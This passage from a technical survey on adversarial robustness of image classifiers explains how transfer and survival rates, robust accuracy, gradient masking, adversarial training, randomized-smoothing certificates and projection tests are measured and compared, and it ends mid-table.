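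Papers that test a second classifier also differ in how they treat images that this classifier gets wrong even without an attack. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) excludes images that the source model gets wrong. *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions* (Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues, 2020) keeps only images that both models get right. *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (Waseda, Nishikawa and colleagues, 2021) adds the condition that the attack fooled the source model.

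| Rate | Source model right on the clean image? | Receiving model right on the clean image? | Source model fooled? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurakin and colleagues, all images | not required | not required | not required |
| Su and colleagues | required | not required | not required |
| Kurakin and colleagues, source successes | required | not required | required |
| Inkawhich and colleagues | required | required | not required |
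| Waseda and colleagues; Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny | required | required | required |

Waseda and colleagues then divide the images that meet all three conditions into "unfooled", "different mistake" and "same mistake". If the further change in the worked example were a switch to another classifier, these groups would make up 25%, 15% and 60% of those images. The same-mistake share is a same-label survival rate. It is also the success rate of a targeted attack only if the adversarial label is the class the attacker was aiming for.

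A targeted attack can cause many errors but rarely the intended one. One that Inkawhich and colleagues tested made the receiving model misclassify 48.6% of images, but produced the target class on only 1.4%.

The drawback of strict conditions is that they leave an unusual set of images. Su and colleagues tested 18 ImageNet networks and found that only 327 of 1,000 randomly chosen images were classified correctly by all 18. Those images are presumably easier than average. The selection seems to have done little harm here, because when the researchers repeated their experiments on the 327 images, the results agreed with their main findings.

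A demanding attack setting can narrow the selection further. Su and colleagues ran the Carlini–Wagner attack with the confidence parameter κ, the required lead in score, set to 40. Its success rate was close to zero on one small network, although that network was among the easiest to fool, judged by the size of the perturbation needed. The attack failed because the network's scores rarely reach a lead of 40. A survival rate for that network would cover only the few images on which the attack succeeded, and it could be high even though the attack failed on nearly all the others.

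### What to compare the rate with

The worked example assumes that the further change has no effect on the 200 images that the attacker didn't flip. In practice, compression or photography usually causes some errors by itself. Suppose compression alone made the classifier misclassify 10% of the clean images it had classified correctly. Even if compression completely removed the perturbations, about 80 of the 800 adversarial examples would still be misclassified. The measured survival rate of 75% should then be compared with a baseline of 10% rather than zero.

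An extreme case shows why this baseline is needed. If every adversarial example is replaced with a plain grey square, the classifier gives the same answer each time. With 1,000 equally common classes, that answer is wrong for 99.9% of the images, so the survival rate is 99.9% even though nothing of the attack remains. Running the clean images through the same change would reveal the problem, because they would be misclassified just as often. *Enhancing Robustness of Machine Learning Systems via Data Transformations* builds this check into the denominator, which counts only clean images that the classifier still gets right after they pass through the whole defence.

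The equivalent check for a second classifier is its prediction on the clean image. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (Katzir and Elovici, 2021) counts a same-label transfer only if the receiving model's prediction changes to the source model's adversarial label. This excludes images to which the receiving model already gave that wrong label before the perturbation.

Robust accuracy also cannot be higher than clean accuracy, because the budget includes a perturbation of zero. Kurakin and colleagues nevertheless found a network, trained on FGSM images, that was 76.6% accurate on clean images and 88.7% accurate on FGSM images at 8/255. FGSM uses the true label to compute the perturbation, and the network had learned to exploit the resulting regular pattern, an effect they call "label leaking". The 88.7% came from a faulty test, and they recommend using one-step attacks that do not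 have direct access to the true label.

Random noise of equal size is a second baseline, which shows how many predictions flip because of the size of the change, regardless of its direction. Very few usually flip for small budgets and ordinary networks, as the noise experiments in the first section showed. At larger budgets the noise may cause errors, and some images are much more fragile than others. Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues (2021), in *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks*, allowed changes of up to 38/255 and compared their attacks with uniform noise, Gaussian noise and contrast changes under the same L∞ limit.

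Noise is also a useful control when testing a further change to the images, such as compression. If compression leaves the classifier wrong on 75% of adversarial examples but only 5% of equally noisy images, the direction of the perturbation still matters after compression. If both figures are 75%, there is no evidence that it does.

Same-label rates should also be compared with a third baseline, the rate of agreement expected by chance. In the worked example, 600 of the adversarial examples are still misclassified after the further change, and 480 of those (80%) still get the original adversarial label. If a classifier with ten classes picked its wrong answers at random, it would match a given wrong label one time in nine (11%). With 365 classes, it would match one time in 364 (0.27%).

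Those figures are far too low as a baseline, because classifiers tend to confuse similar classes, such as two breeds of sled dog. Li and colleagues found that for their ResNet-50 under untargeted FGSM, the adversarial label was the class with the second-highest score on the clean image in 41.10% of cases. The classes ranked third, fourth and fifth accounted for another 17.02%, 9.61% and 6.14%. With DeepFool, which moves the image toward the nearest decision boundary, the second-ranked class accounted for 65.79%.

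These percentages give a rough idea of a fairer baseline. Suppose two classifiers ranked the classes identically for every image, and each picked its wrong answer independently with the FGSM frequencies above. They would agree with a probability of about

0.411² + 0.170² + 0.096² + 0.061² ≈ 0.21,

plus a little for the remaining classes. That is nearly 80 times the 0.27% expected from random choice. Two classifiers could thus agree on a wrong label fairly often simply because both find the same pair of classes hard to separate. Real classifiers do not rank classes identically, so researchers would have to measure this baseline for each pair.

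*Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet* (Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues, 2021) found a similar concentration across seven networks. Of the adversarial examples that fooled a second network, 71.1% received one of the five most likely classes for the clean image, and 59.6% received one of the top three. Since the top class was the correct one, only four wrong classes account for the first figure and two for the second. The procedure may have raised both shares, because the researchers tested each image on the other networks at every step of the attack and stopped once it fooled them. An image that has only just crossed a decision boundary is likely to be labelled as a class that was already close.

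Li and colleagues' results suggest that the recovery rate also depends on the strength of the attack. On AlexNet, an older network, their method recovered the clean prediction from the adversarial label in 15.80% of cases, but in only 8.29% when the attack had to reach a confidence above 0.9 in the wrong class. They suspect that the attack must then end in classes other than the usual close alternatives. A runner-up baseline measured with a weak attack may therefore be too high for a strong one.

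### How much of the difference is luck

A rate measured on a sample of images would come out slightly differently on another sample. For a share p of n independent images, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). The same-label survival rate in the worked example is 60% of 800, so its standard error is

√(0.6 × 0.4/800) = 0.0173, or about 1.7 points.

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 3.4 points, on either side of 60%, so it runs from roughly 57% to 63%. A second attack that scored 62% on another 800 images would not be clearly better.

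Smaller samples give much less precise rates, and the sample size isn't always obvious from a paper. Li and colleagues' four DeepFool percentages for ResNet-50 (65.79%, 18.42%, 5.26% and 2.63%) are all multiples of 1/38. If the sample was 38 images, the 95% interval around 65.79% extends about 15 points either way.

The formula also assumes that the images are independent, which fails when an attacker makes several adversarial examples from the same photograph. Katzir and Elovici made 100 adversarial examples from each of 1,000 images of handwritten digits and tried all 100,000 on 100 networks that differed from the source model only in their random starting weights. For each example, they calculated the share of networks it fooled. The standard deviation of this share averaged 0.02 among examples made from the same image, compared with 0.18 across the whole set.

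Nearly all the variation therefore came from the choice of digit, so the 100,000 examples estimated the average transfer rate little more precisely than 1,000 independent ones would have. If the 800 adversarial examples in the worked example came from 80 photographs, ten from each, and nearly all the variation came from the choice of photograph, the margin of error would be about 11 points instead of 3.4.

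The choice of photographs can matter even when each one yields only one adversarial example. In their study of source images, Ozbulak and colleagues began with the 19,025 ImageNet validation images that all seven of their networks classified correctly. The transfer success rate differed by up to 12.5% depending on which 1,000 of these they drew at random. This gap between the most extreme draws is much larger than the usual sampling error, but it is still a good reason to compare attacks on the same images.

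## How many correct predictions withstand the strongest known attack?

Researchers answer this question with robust accuracy, measured for a stated norm and budget. With y for an image's true class, the definition from the previous section becomes:

robust accuracy = share of test images for which f(x + δ) = y for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Nobody can check every δ, because a budget of 8/255 allows each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image up to 17 whole-number settings, and 17^3,072 has 3,780 digits. Researchers instead run attacks and count the images on which every attack fails. A better attack might succeed on some of those images, so the measured figure is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, as Salvatore and colleagues point out.

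The measured rate also tends to fall over time. Mądry and colleagues measured 46% for a CIFAR-10 network in 2017. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of networks built to resist attacks, now lists the entry from their paper at 44.04%.

### Wrong from the start, or right and then flipped

An image can fail the test because the classifier was wrong before any attack, or because the classifier was right but the image lies close enough to a boundary for an attack to flip it. No image fails in both ways, so the two shares add up:

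robust error = P( f(x) ≠ y ) + P( f(x) = y, but f(x + δ) ≠ y for some δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε )

The first term is the ordinary error rate and the second is the boundary error. Hongyang Zhang and colleagues introduced this kind of split in 2019, as *VanillaBench* notes. The table applies the split to four networks from the CIFAR-10 leaderboard at 8/255, and to the classifier from the previous section that labels every image "cat".

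| Classifier | Ordinary error | Boundary error | Robust error | Correct predictions that survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 5.22% | 94.78% | 100% | 0% |
| Same architecture, trained to resist attacks | 7.84% | 24.43% | 32.27% | 73.5% |
| Top of the leaderboard | 6.32% | 19.97% | 26.29% | 78.7% |
| Small network with provable robustness | 55.27% | 12.09% | 67.36% | 73.0% |
| Always "cat" | 90% | 0% | 90% | 100% |

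The two least accurate classifiers have the lowest boundary errors because they have fewer correct predictions for an attack to flip. A low boundary error, or a high share of correct predictions that withstand the attack, therefore indicates a good classifier only if its ordinary error is also low. Robust error counts both ordinary and boundary errors.

The split also shows why the leaderboard's figures are not enough to calculate prediction stability. The top network misclassifies 632 of the 10,000 test images without any attack, and the evaluators had no reason to try to change those predictions. Stability could be as high as 73.71% + 6.32% = 80.03% if none of them can be changed, but it is no higher than the robust accuracy of 73.71% if all of them can.

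### AutoAttack and the leaderboard

An upper bound is useful only if the attacks used to measure it are strong, and a team that tests its own defence can get a high figure by choosing a weak attack. AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein published in 2020, removes most of that choice. It runs four attacks in a standard configuration, and an image counts as robust only if all four fail. The four include modified versions of PGD and a black-box attack, Square Attack, which uses the network's scores but no gradient. *RobustBench*, the paper that introduced the leaderboard, reports that AutoAttack improved on almost all of the original evaluations in a large-scale study.

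Combining attacks helps because they fail on different images. If one attack leaves 60 of 100 images correctly classified and another leaves 62, the two together may leave far fewer than 60.

The maintainers of RobustBench run AutoAttack on every entry, but they worry that people will design defences around it. They therefore also accept results from adaptive attacks, each designed for a particular defence, and mark entries where AutoAttack's result looks unreliable. The leaderboard has one column for accuracy under AutoAttack and another for accuracy under the strongest known attack. The second figure is lower if someone has found an attack stronger than AutoAttack.

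Four defended networks at the bottom of the CIFAR-10 list have robust accuracies below 2%. All four classify between 89% and 94% of clean images correctly, and two come from papers at major conferences.

### How a defence can hide its gradient

Most strong attacks follow the gradient, so a defence can defeat them by making the gradient zero, random or misleading, even if all the adversarial examples still exist. This effect is known as gradient masking or obfuscation. Defensive distillation, described earlier, caused it by accident. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), a benchmark of attacks on published defences, lists gradient masking as the most common reason for incorrect claims of robustness.

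A 2021 defence added to an already robust network a neural ODE block, which computes its output by solving a differential equation. The original network had a robust accuracy of 66.56%. With the block, robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 71.28%, apparently a gain of almost five points.

Evaluators then attacked the original network, which had no such block, and tried the resulting images on the defended one. Together with AutoAttack, these images reduced the defended network's robust accuracy to 64.20%, below that of the original. AutoAttack had therefore missed adversarial examples within the budget for 708 of the 10,000 test images.

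The same thing happened to MeanSparse, a 2024 method that suppresses small variations in a trained network's internal features. This also removes much of the gradient that an attacker would follow. The evaluators got around this with a technique called BPDA, using the real suppression step to compute the prediction but a smooth approximation of it to compute the gradient. The last row of the table comes from the RobustBench list for CIFAR-100, a similar image collection with 100 classes.

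| Added component | Network without it | With it, under AutoAttack | With it, under the best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural ODE block, CIFAR-10 | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| MeanSparse on the top CIFAR-10 network | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse on another CIFAR-10 network | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

In all four cases the component seemed to help under AutoAttack, and in all four the gain disappeared under a better attack.

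If an attack with less information does better than one with more, that is a warning sign of a hidden gradient. A 2020 defence called k-Winners-Take-All keeps only the largest outputs in each layer and sets the rest to zero, so its scores change in jumps. AutoAttack reduced its robust accuracy to 18.50%. Thirty restarts of Square Attack, which needs no gradient, and one run of a PGD variant together reduced it to 7.40%.

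Adaptive attacks take a lot of expert time, so AutoAdvExBench tested whether AI agents could write them. The best agent worked through four sub-tasks in the order a human attacker would. It broke 18 of 24 defences written as exercises, but only 9 of 51 in researchers' own code. Agents built for other coding benchmarks broke none. These results are from early 2025, and agents have improved so much since that they could probably break many more defences today, which would lower some published robust accuracies that nobody has had time to check.

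### Training on attacked images

The standard way to raise robust accuracy is adversarial training, in which the network learns from attacked images instead of clean ones. If θ stands for the network's weights, training looks for

the θ that minimises the average, over training images, of the highest loss L(x + δ, y) with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

For each batch of images, PGD searches for the worst δ against the current network, and an ordinary training step then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images. Many teams use TRADES, a version by Zhang and colleagues whose loss has one term for accuracy on clean images and another for how much the attack changes the network's output, much like the two parts of robust error. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) estimates that a training step with a ten-step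 attack takes nine times as much computation as a normal one.

### The best results by late 2026

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the highest accuracy under attack on the leaderboard rose from 44.04% for Mądry and colleagues' network to 65.87% in 2020, 71.07% in 2023 and 73.71% in 2024. Bartoldson and colleagues set the 2024 record with a network that classifies 93.68% of clean images correctly, so about 79 of every 100 of its correct predictions withstand the strongest known attack. They added 300 million synthetic images to CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images.

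They also trained many smaller networks to estimate how robust accuracy grows with the size of the network and the amount of data. Their fitted curves level off near 90%, and by their estimate, getting there would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best processors of the time. (People also misclassify some of the attacked images, so not all of the remaining error is the network's fault.)

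The record has hardly changed since. VanillaBench found in July 2026 that the newest entry on the leaderboard dated from 2024. VanillaBench lists a MeanSparse network as the most robust on CIFAR-10, at 75.28%, but only because it uses the AutoAttack column. That network ranks second under the strongest known attack.

Stalder, Grewe and colleagues (2026), in *A combination of noise and bilateral filters*, add random noise to each image, then smooth it repeatedly with a filter that preserves edges, and give the result to an adversarially trained network. Under standard AutoAttack, this system's accuracy was 74.32%, which would be a new record if no stronger attack were known. But the noise is different on every run, so a gradient from one run partly reflects that run's noise. When the attack averaged the gradient over many runs, accuracy fell to 73.00%.

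For one of Stalder and colleagues' smaller networks, the noise and filter raised robust accuracy by 7.0 points under standard AutoAttack but by only 2.1 under the averaging version. They suspect that the filter masks gradients, which would explain part of the gain they saw at larger budgets and in the L2 norm. Some of the gain remained under an attack they designed to get around the filter, so the method probably helps. Their largest system needed about a third of the record network's training computation, but it classifies only 90.12% of clean images correctly.

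On ImageNet, where the usual budget is 4/255, VanillaBench reports that the leaderboard's best network under AutoAttack has 62.12% accuracy against that attack and 78.80% on clean images. It is another MeanSparse network. Better attacks lowered the accuracy of such networks on the CIFAR datasets by two to three percentage points, so 62.12% may be too high by a similar amount.

Some papers outside the leaderboard report higher ImageNet figures. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) trained very large networks on web-scale data and reached 71.0% under AutoAttack and 83.9% on clean images. *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data* (2025) reports the highest figure, 71.54%, but its abstract does not state the budget. Scale seems to have helped more on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, but both figures come from AutoAttack, and an adaptive attack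 might lower them.

Networks trained to resist attacks make more errors on clean images than ordinary networks do. VanillaBench compared each robust network on the leaderboard with an ordinary one of the same or a similar architecture. On average, the robust networks were 7.6 percentage points less accurate on clean CIFAR-10 images and 8.5 points less accurate on clean ImageNet images.

### Proving that a prediction cannot change

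A certificate is a proof that no perturbation within the budget changes a prediction. Certificates give a lower bound on robust accuracy, and attacks give an upper bound. The designers of the small provably robust network in the first table proved a robust accuracy of at least 32.24%, and its accuracy under attack was 32.64%, so the true value is known to within 40 of the 10,000 test images. But the network classifies fewer than half of the clean images correctly, and proofs of this kind have been hard to extend to large networks.

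Randomized smoothing avoids that problem because it treats the network as a black box. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, build a new classifier g from an ordinary one, f, by taking a vote:

1. Make many copies of the image and add fresh Gaussian noise, with standard deviation σ, to every value in each copy.
2. Classify every copy with f.
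3. Return the class that f gives most often.

Suppose that f gives the winning class with probability at least p_A and every other class with probability at most p_B. Then g returns the same class for every perturbation with an L2 length below

R = (σ/2) × ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) ),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the matching number of standard deviations on the normal curve. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.977) is 2. If all that is known about the other classes is that they share the remaining votes, p_B is 1 − p_A and the formula becomes R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p_A). With σ = 0.25 and 97.7% of the vote, R is 0.5.

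The proof looks for the worst possible f. Of all the classifiers that would give "cat" 97.7% of the vote around the original image, which would lose the most votes when the image moves by δ? Cohen and colleagues show that it is one with a flat boundary at right angles to δ. For that classifier, the share of votes for "cat" after the move is

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ ).

A move of 0.25 reduces the share from 97.7% to Φ(1), or 84%, and a move of 0.5 reduces it to exactly half. Any other f keeps at least as many votes, so "cat" still wins at any distance below 0.5. No larger radius can be proved from the votes alone, because this worst-case classifier would flip at any greater distance.

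This guarantee is consistent with the earlier finding that a network can be stable under heavy noise and still have a decision boundary very close by. It applies to the vote, g, and the ordinary network f may still misclassify the altered image when run on it once, without noise. The noise is also far larger than the perturbations it protects against. On an ImageNet image with 150,528 values, noise with σ = 0.25 has a typical length of 0.25 × √150,528 ≈ 97, about 194 times the certified radius of 0.5.

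The price is accuracy, since f has to classify very noisy images. Cohen and colleagues report these results for ImageNet, with the best noise level for each radius:

| L2 radius | Noise level σ | Accuracy on clean images | Accurate and certified at that radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 37% |
| 2.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 19% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 44% | 12% |

These figures are not comparable with the leaderboard's because they use different norms. Changing every value in an ImageNet image by 4/255 produces a perturbation with an L2 length of about 6.1, twice the largest radius in the table. If every value changes by the same amount, a radius of 0.5 covers a change of only about a third of one step on the 0–255 scale.

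### What a certificate leaves open

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so researchers estimate it from a sample of votes and use a cautious lower limit. The certificate then has a small chance of being wrong, and the number of votes caps the radius. With 100 votes and an allowed error rate of one in a thousand, even a unanimous result gives a lower limit of only 93.3% and a radius of 1.5σ. With 10,000 unanimous votes, the radius would be 3.2σ. If the lower limit is not above 50%, the method gives no prediction.

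The certificate also doesn't show whether the class is right. Cohen and colleagues call a prediction "correct" if the sampled vote returns the class that g would return with unlimited votes, and "accurate" if that class is also the image's true class. Suppose the network mistakes a dog for a cat and 97.7% of the noisy copies get the label "cat". The radius is 0.5, the same as it would be for a real cat, and the certificate guarantees that no smaller perturbation can change the wrong label.

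A certificate therefore proves only that a prediction is stable. The prediction must also be correct to count toward robust accuracy, so the last column of the table leaves out wrong predictions, even stable ones.

### Certificates shaped to the data

The certified region in Cohen and colleagues' method is a ball, which extends equally far in every direction. Real photographs vary much more in some directions than in others, and later work has changed the region's shape to reflect this. In *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness*, Pfrommer, Anderson and Sojoudi (2023) project each image onto the directions in which the training images vary most, then add noise in those directions. The projection removes any change along the other directions, so such a change cannot affect the prediction. The certified region is therefore a cylinder, with a limited radius in the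 directions the projection keeps and no limit in the others.

*Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations* (Niazi, Anani and colleagues, November 2026) presents a version that fits the noise to each image separately. The method finds the 500 training images nearest to the image, works out the directions in which those neighbours differ, and adds noise along each direction in proportion to their spread. The certified region is an ellipsoid that extends r times the neighbours' standard deviation in each direction, where r is the radius from the voting formula. With σ = 0.5 and 100 unanimous votes, r is 0.75, so the region extends 7.5 in a direction with a standard deviation of 10 and 0.075 in a direction with a standard deviation of 0.1.

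Niazi and colleagues compared this with ordinary smoothing on several tasks. One was to decide whether the person in a photograph was smiling:

| σ | Certified accuracy, ordinary smoothing | Certified accuracy, manifold smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 93% | 92% |
| 0.05 | 87% | 92% |
| 0.10 | 72% | 92% |
| 0.50 | 45% | 92% |
| 1.00 | 45% | 86% |

The difference is too large to be luck, even with only 100 test images. But the same σ does not mean the same amount of noise in both methods. In ordinary smoothing, σ = 0.5 adds noise with a standard deviation of half the brightness range to every pixel value, which nearly destroys the picture. In manifold smoothing, it adds noise half as large as the spread of similar photographs. The 45% may be an example of stable but useless predictions, because a network that gave the same answer for every heavily noised face would still be right about as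 often as that answer was true.

The two methods also protect against different things. Niazi and colleagues aim at natural variation instead of deliberate attacks, and their ellipsoid extends only in the directions in which the 500 neighbours differ. An FGSM or PGD perturbation changes every pixel value and isn't restricted to those directions, so the perturbed image will almost always fall outside the ellipsoid.

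The proof also assumes that the noise keeps the shape computed for the original image. A classifier in use receives only the altered image, and looking up that image's neighbours could give it a different shape and a different vote. Niazi and colleagues cite earlier work showing that input-dependent noise can invalidate a certificate unless the noise changes slowly from one image to the next.

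## Does the wrong prediction survive when the perturbation is projected onto fewer dimensions?

Pfrommer and colleagues' certificate, described in the previous section, uses a projection to discard any change outside a chosen set of directions. Other researchers have applied projections to images that already fool a classifier. If the wrong prediction disappears, the attack may have depended on the discarded directions, or it may have stopped so close to the decision boundary that losing any part of the perturbation would have restored the correct prediction. The result alone therefore does not show that discarding those directions is a good defence.

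### Three tests that use the same projection

A subspace V consists of every mixture of a few fixed patterns. If there are d patterns and none is a mixture of the others, V has d dimensions. The orthogonal projection of a perturbation δ onto V, written Pδ, is the point of V nearest to δ. If the patterns q₁, …, q_d all have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, then

Pδ = (q₁·δ)q₁ + … + (q_d·δ)q_d.

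The discarded part, δ − Pδ, is at right angles to every vector in V, so by Pythagoras's theorem the squared lengths of Pδ and δ − Pδ add up to the squared length of δ.

In a two-pixel image, the perturbation (3, 4) has a squared length of 25. Projecting it onto the subspace where only the first pixel changes gives (3, 0) and keeps 9/25, or 36%, of the squared length. Projecting it onto the subspace where both pixels change equally gives (3.5, 3.5) and keeps 98%. Both subspaces have one dimension, so the number of dimensions does not alone determine how much of a perturbation is left.

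Researchers use projection in three tests, which can give different answers for the same image and subspace:

- Project only the perturbation, and classify x + Pδ. The original picture stays intact.
- Project the whole attacked image, and classify P(x + δ). This also removes part of the picture, so the result needs comparing with the prediction on the projected clean image, Px.
- Search for a new perturbation inside V. This doesn't measure whether an existing adversarial example survives. It measures whether the classifier has any adversarial examples that use only the directions in V.

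### What a linear classifier predicts

Take again the cat-and-dog classifier, with score f(x) = w·x + b. The shortest perturbation that reaches the boundary is r = −f(x)·w/‖w‖², and an attack with overshoot η uses δ = (1 + η)r. Let ρ be the fraction of the squared length of w that lies in the subspace:

ρ = ‖Pw‖²/‖w‖².

Since w·Pw = ‖Pw‖², the projected perturbation changes the score by

w·Pδ = −(1 + η) × f(x) × ‖Pw‖²/‖w‖² = −(1 + η)ρ × f(x).

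The new score is f(x) × (1 − (1 + η)ρ), so the prediction stays flipped only if (1 + η)ρ is greater than 1.

A new attack inside V should move the image along Pw, the direction in V that changes the score fastest. Moving one unit in this direction changes the score by ‖Pw‖, so the attack needs a length of f(x)/‖Pw‖, which is 1/√ρ times the original shortest length, ‖r‖.

Suppose the cat scores 1.5 and ρ is 0.25. The table gives lengths as multiples of the shortest unprojected perturbation that reaches the boundary.

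| Attack | Length before projection | Length after projection | Score after projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool, η = 0.02 | 1.02 | 0.51 | 1.12, "cat" |
| η = 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.75, "cat" |
| η just over 3 | just over 4 | just over 2 | just below 0, "dog" |
| New attack inside the subspace | no projection needed | just over 2 | just below 0, "dog" |

The last two rows end with the same perturbation, because the projected perturbation also points along Pw. Projection halves the length of the original perturbation, and each remaining unit of length moves the score half as far, so a quarter of the effect remains. An attacker who starts inside the subspace avoids the first halving, and so needs a perturbation twice as long instead of four times as long. A classifier could therefore have a survival rate of 0% under this projection and still be easy to attack in the same subspace.

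Projecting the whole image can also change the clean image's score from f(x) to f(Px), so the perturbed image's score becomes f(Px) − (1 + η)ρ × f(x). If the projection reduces the clean cat's score from 1.5 to 0.3, the DeepFool perturbation lowers it by a further 0.38 and the prediction becomes "dog", although the same perturbation failed when the picture stayed intact. If the projected clean image scored below zero, the prediction would be "dog" even without the perturbation.

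Deep networks have curved boundaries. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025), which studied classifiers that first clean each image with a generative model, found evidence that attacks exploit this curvature. The rules for ρ and η are therefore approximations, though some of the experiments below match them closely.

### The directions that networks use

The most detailed projection experiments are in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* by Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018). They wanted to know whether attacks use the same directions that a network uses to recognise ordinary images, or different ones.

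For each class, they used DeepFool to move images to the decision boundary, measured how sharply the boundary curved in each direction, and averaged the results to get a list of directions ordered by curvature. They kept the d most curved or the d flattest directions per class, projected whole clean images onto them, and measured the network's accuracy. In many cases, a relatively small number of the most curved directions was enough to determine the network's predictions. Moving along the flattest directions hardly changed the scores over a wide range.

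Jetley and colleagues then projected DeepFool, FGSM and universal perturbations onto the same subspaces. A universal perturbation is a single pattern that fools a network on many images. The subspaces most useful for classifying clean images also held the largest share of the perturbations' length.

Finally, they ran DeepFool inside various subspaces by projecting the gradient before each step. For this test they built the subspaces from DeepFool perturbations, ordering the directions by how strongly the perturbations for different images shared them. The attack succeeded with a small perturbation when the object was still recognisable in the projected image, but needed a large one when it was not.

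They concluded that networks are vulnerable along the directions they use for classification, and that a defence therefore cannot discard those directions without losing accuracy. This is expected in the linear case, because a subspace that contains most of w is useful both for classifying images and for attacking them. But the overlap need not be complete, and their downsampling experiment suggests that it isn't.

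### From 100% to 32.75%, and back to 94.35%

Jetley and colleagues used DeepFool to perturb 2,000 randomly chosen test images against an ImageNet version of AlexNet, with images 227 pixels wide and high. They shrank the attacked images, enlarged them back to 227 pixels, and gave them to the network. Resizing removes fine detail from the whole image, so it acts roughly like a projection onto coarser patterns. They also repeated the test with every perturbation scaled up by as much as ten times.

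The "fooling rate" below is the share of images whose predicted label changes. The second column is an estimate, calculated by dividing the average perturbation length after resizing by the average length before resizing, then squaring the result.

| Reduced size, pixels per side | Squared length of perturbation left | Accuracy on clean images | Fooling rate, original perturbation | Twice as large | Five times | Ten times |
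|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 227 (no reduction) | 100% | 57.75% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 200 | 69% | 55.80% | 32.75% | 77.25% | 94.35% | 97.65% |
| 150 | 54% | 53.50% | 35.55% | 58.35% | 89.25% | 95.65% |
| 120 | 43% | 51.75% | 36.15% | 49.80% | 82.95% | 92.90% |
| 100 | 35% | 48.10% | 41.65% | 49.25% | 74.80% | 88.30% |

Shrinking images to 200 pixels cut the fooling rate of the original perturbations from 100% to 32.75% and lowered accuracy by less than two points. But when Jetley and colleagues made the perturbations five times larger, without changing their direction, the fooling rate rose to 94.35%. The perturbation left after resizing was still only about 1% of the image's norm.

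The initial fall is therefore weak evidence about whether the attack's direction survives resizing. If resizing leaves 69% of the squared length, the linear rule requires a perturbation about 1.45 times as long as the shortest one, but DeepFool's usual overshoot makes it only 1.02 times as long. A low survival rate may mean only that the attacker stopped early, which is easy to check by repeating the test with larger perturbations.

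The linear rule doesn't fit all of the table. It predicts that doubling the perturbations would restore every flip at 200 pixels, since 2 × 0.69 is more than 1, but the measured rate was 77.25%. At 100 pixels, tripling them should have been just enough, but the rate was 59.95%. The share of squared length left after resizing varies from image to image, and resizing also changes the clean image and its scores.

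The rule also doesn't explain why the fooling rate for the original perturbations rises from 32.75% to 41.65% as the images get smaller. Less of the perturbation is left at each smaller size, so the rate should fall. It probably rises because resizing itself flips some labels. Accuracy on clean images drops by 9.65 percentage points between 227 and 100 pixels, so resizing must have changed at least that share of the labels. It may also have changed some wrong labels to other wrong labels, which wouldn't affect accuracy.

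This problem affects the fooling rates themselves much more than the comparison across a row. Resizing is the same throughout the 200-pixel row, so the rise from 32.75% to 94.35% must come from the larger perturbations. Their size alone probably doesn't explain the rise, because random noise ten times as long as the adversarial perturbation flipped few predictions in Sutton and colleagues' ImageNet experiment.

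The table also casts doubt on the claim that attacks and classification use exactly the same directions. At 100 pixels the network keeps 83% of its original accuracy, while the perturbations keep only about 35% of their squared length. Much of the perturbation was in fine detail that the network largely did not need to classify images correctly.

The coarse part of the perturbations was still enough for an attack. Shrinking an image keeps mainly its broad, smooth patterns, which are called low-frequency. An image 100 pixels wide has 19% as many values as one 227 pixels wide, so a perturbation spread evenly over all frequencies would keep about 19% of its squared length. The DeepFool perturbations kept about 35%, so they were weighted toward low frequencies. When made ten times larger, they changed 88.30% of the labels after the resizing.

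Jetley and colleagues also attacked the resized versions of the network directly, at 100 and 120 pixels, by restricting DeepFool to the space of the shrunken perturbations. This produced smaller successful perturbations than enlarging the old ones did. *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) proposes a defence that projects every image onto a small set of directions learned from the data, on the grounds that many perturbations lie in directions this can remove. Jetley and colleagues' results suggest testing such defences with an attack that searches within the remaining directions, because perturbations computed without the projection will understate what an attacker can do.

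### How many dimensions does an attacker need?

Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023), in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, measured how well new attacks work inside random subspaces. They tested a small network on handwritten digits, a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. For each image they picked a new subspace, either by selecting some of the pixel values at random or by drawing random directions, and ran PGD inside it.

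Write n for the number of values in the image, d for the dimension of the subspace and ε for the budget. They found that the success rate depended almost entirely on one number:

ε × (d/n)^(1/q), where 1/p + 1/q = 1

and p identifies the norm. For the L2 norm, p and q are both 2, so the available budget is in effect multiplied by √(d/n). For the L∞ norm, q is 1 and the multiplier is d/n. To succeed as often as an attacker who can change everything, an attacker with a smaller share of the dimensions needs these budgets:

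| Share of dimensions available | L2 budget | L∞ budget |
|---|---|---|
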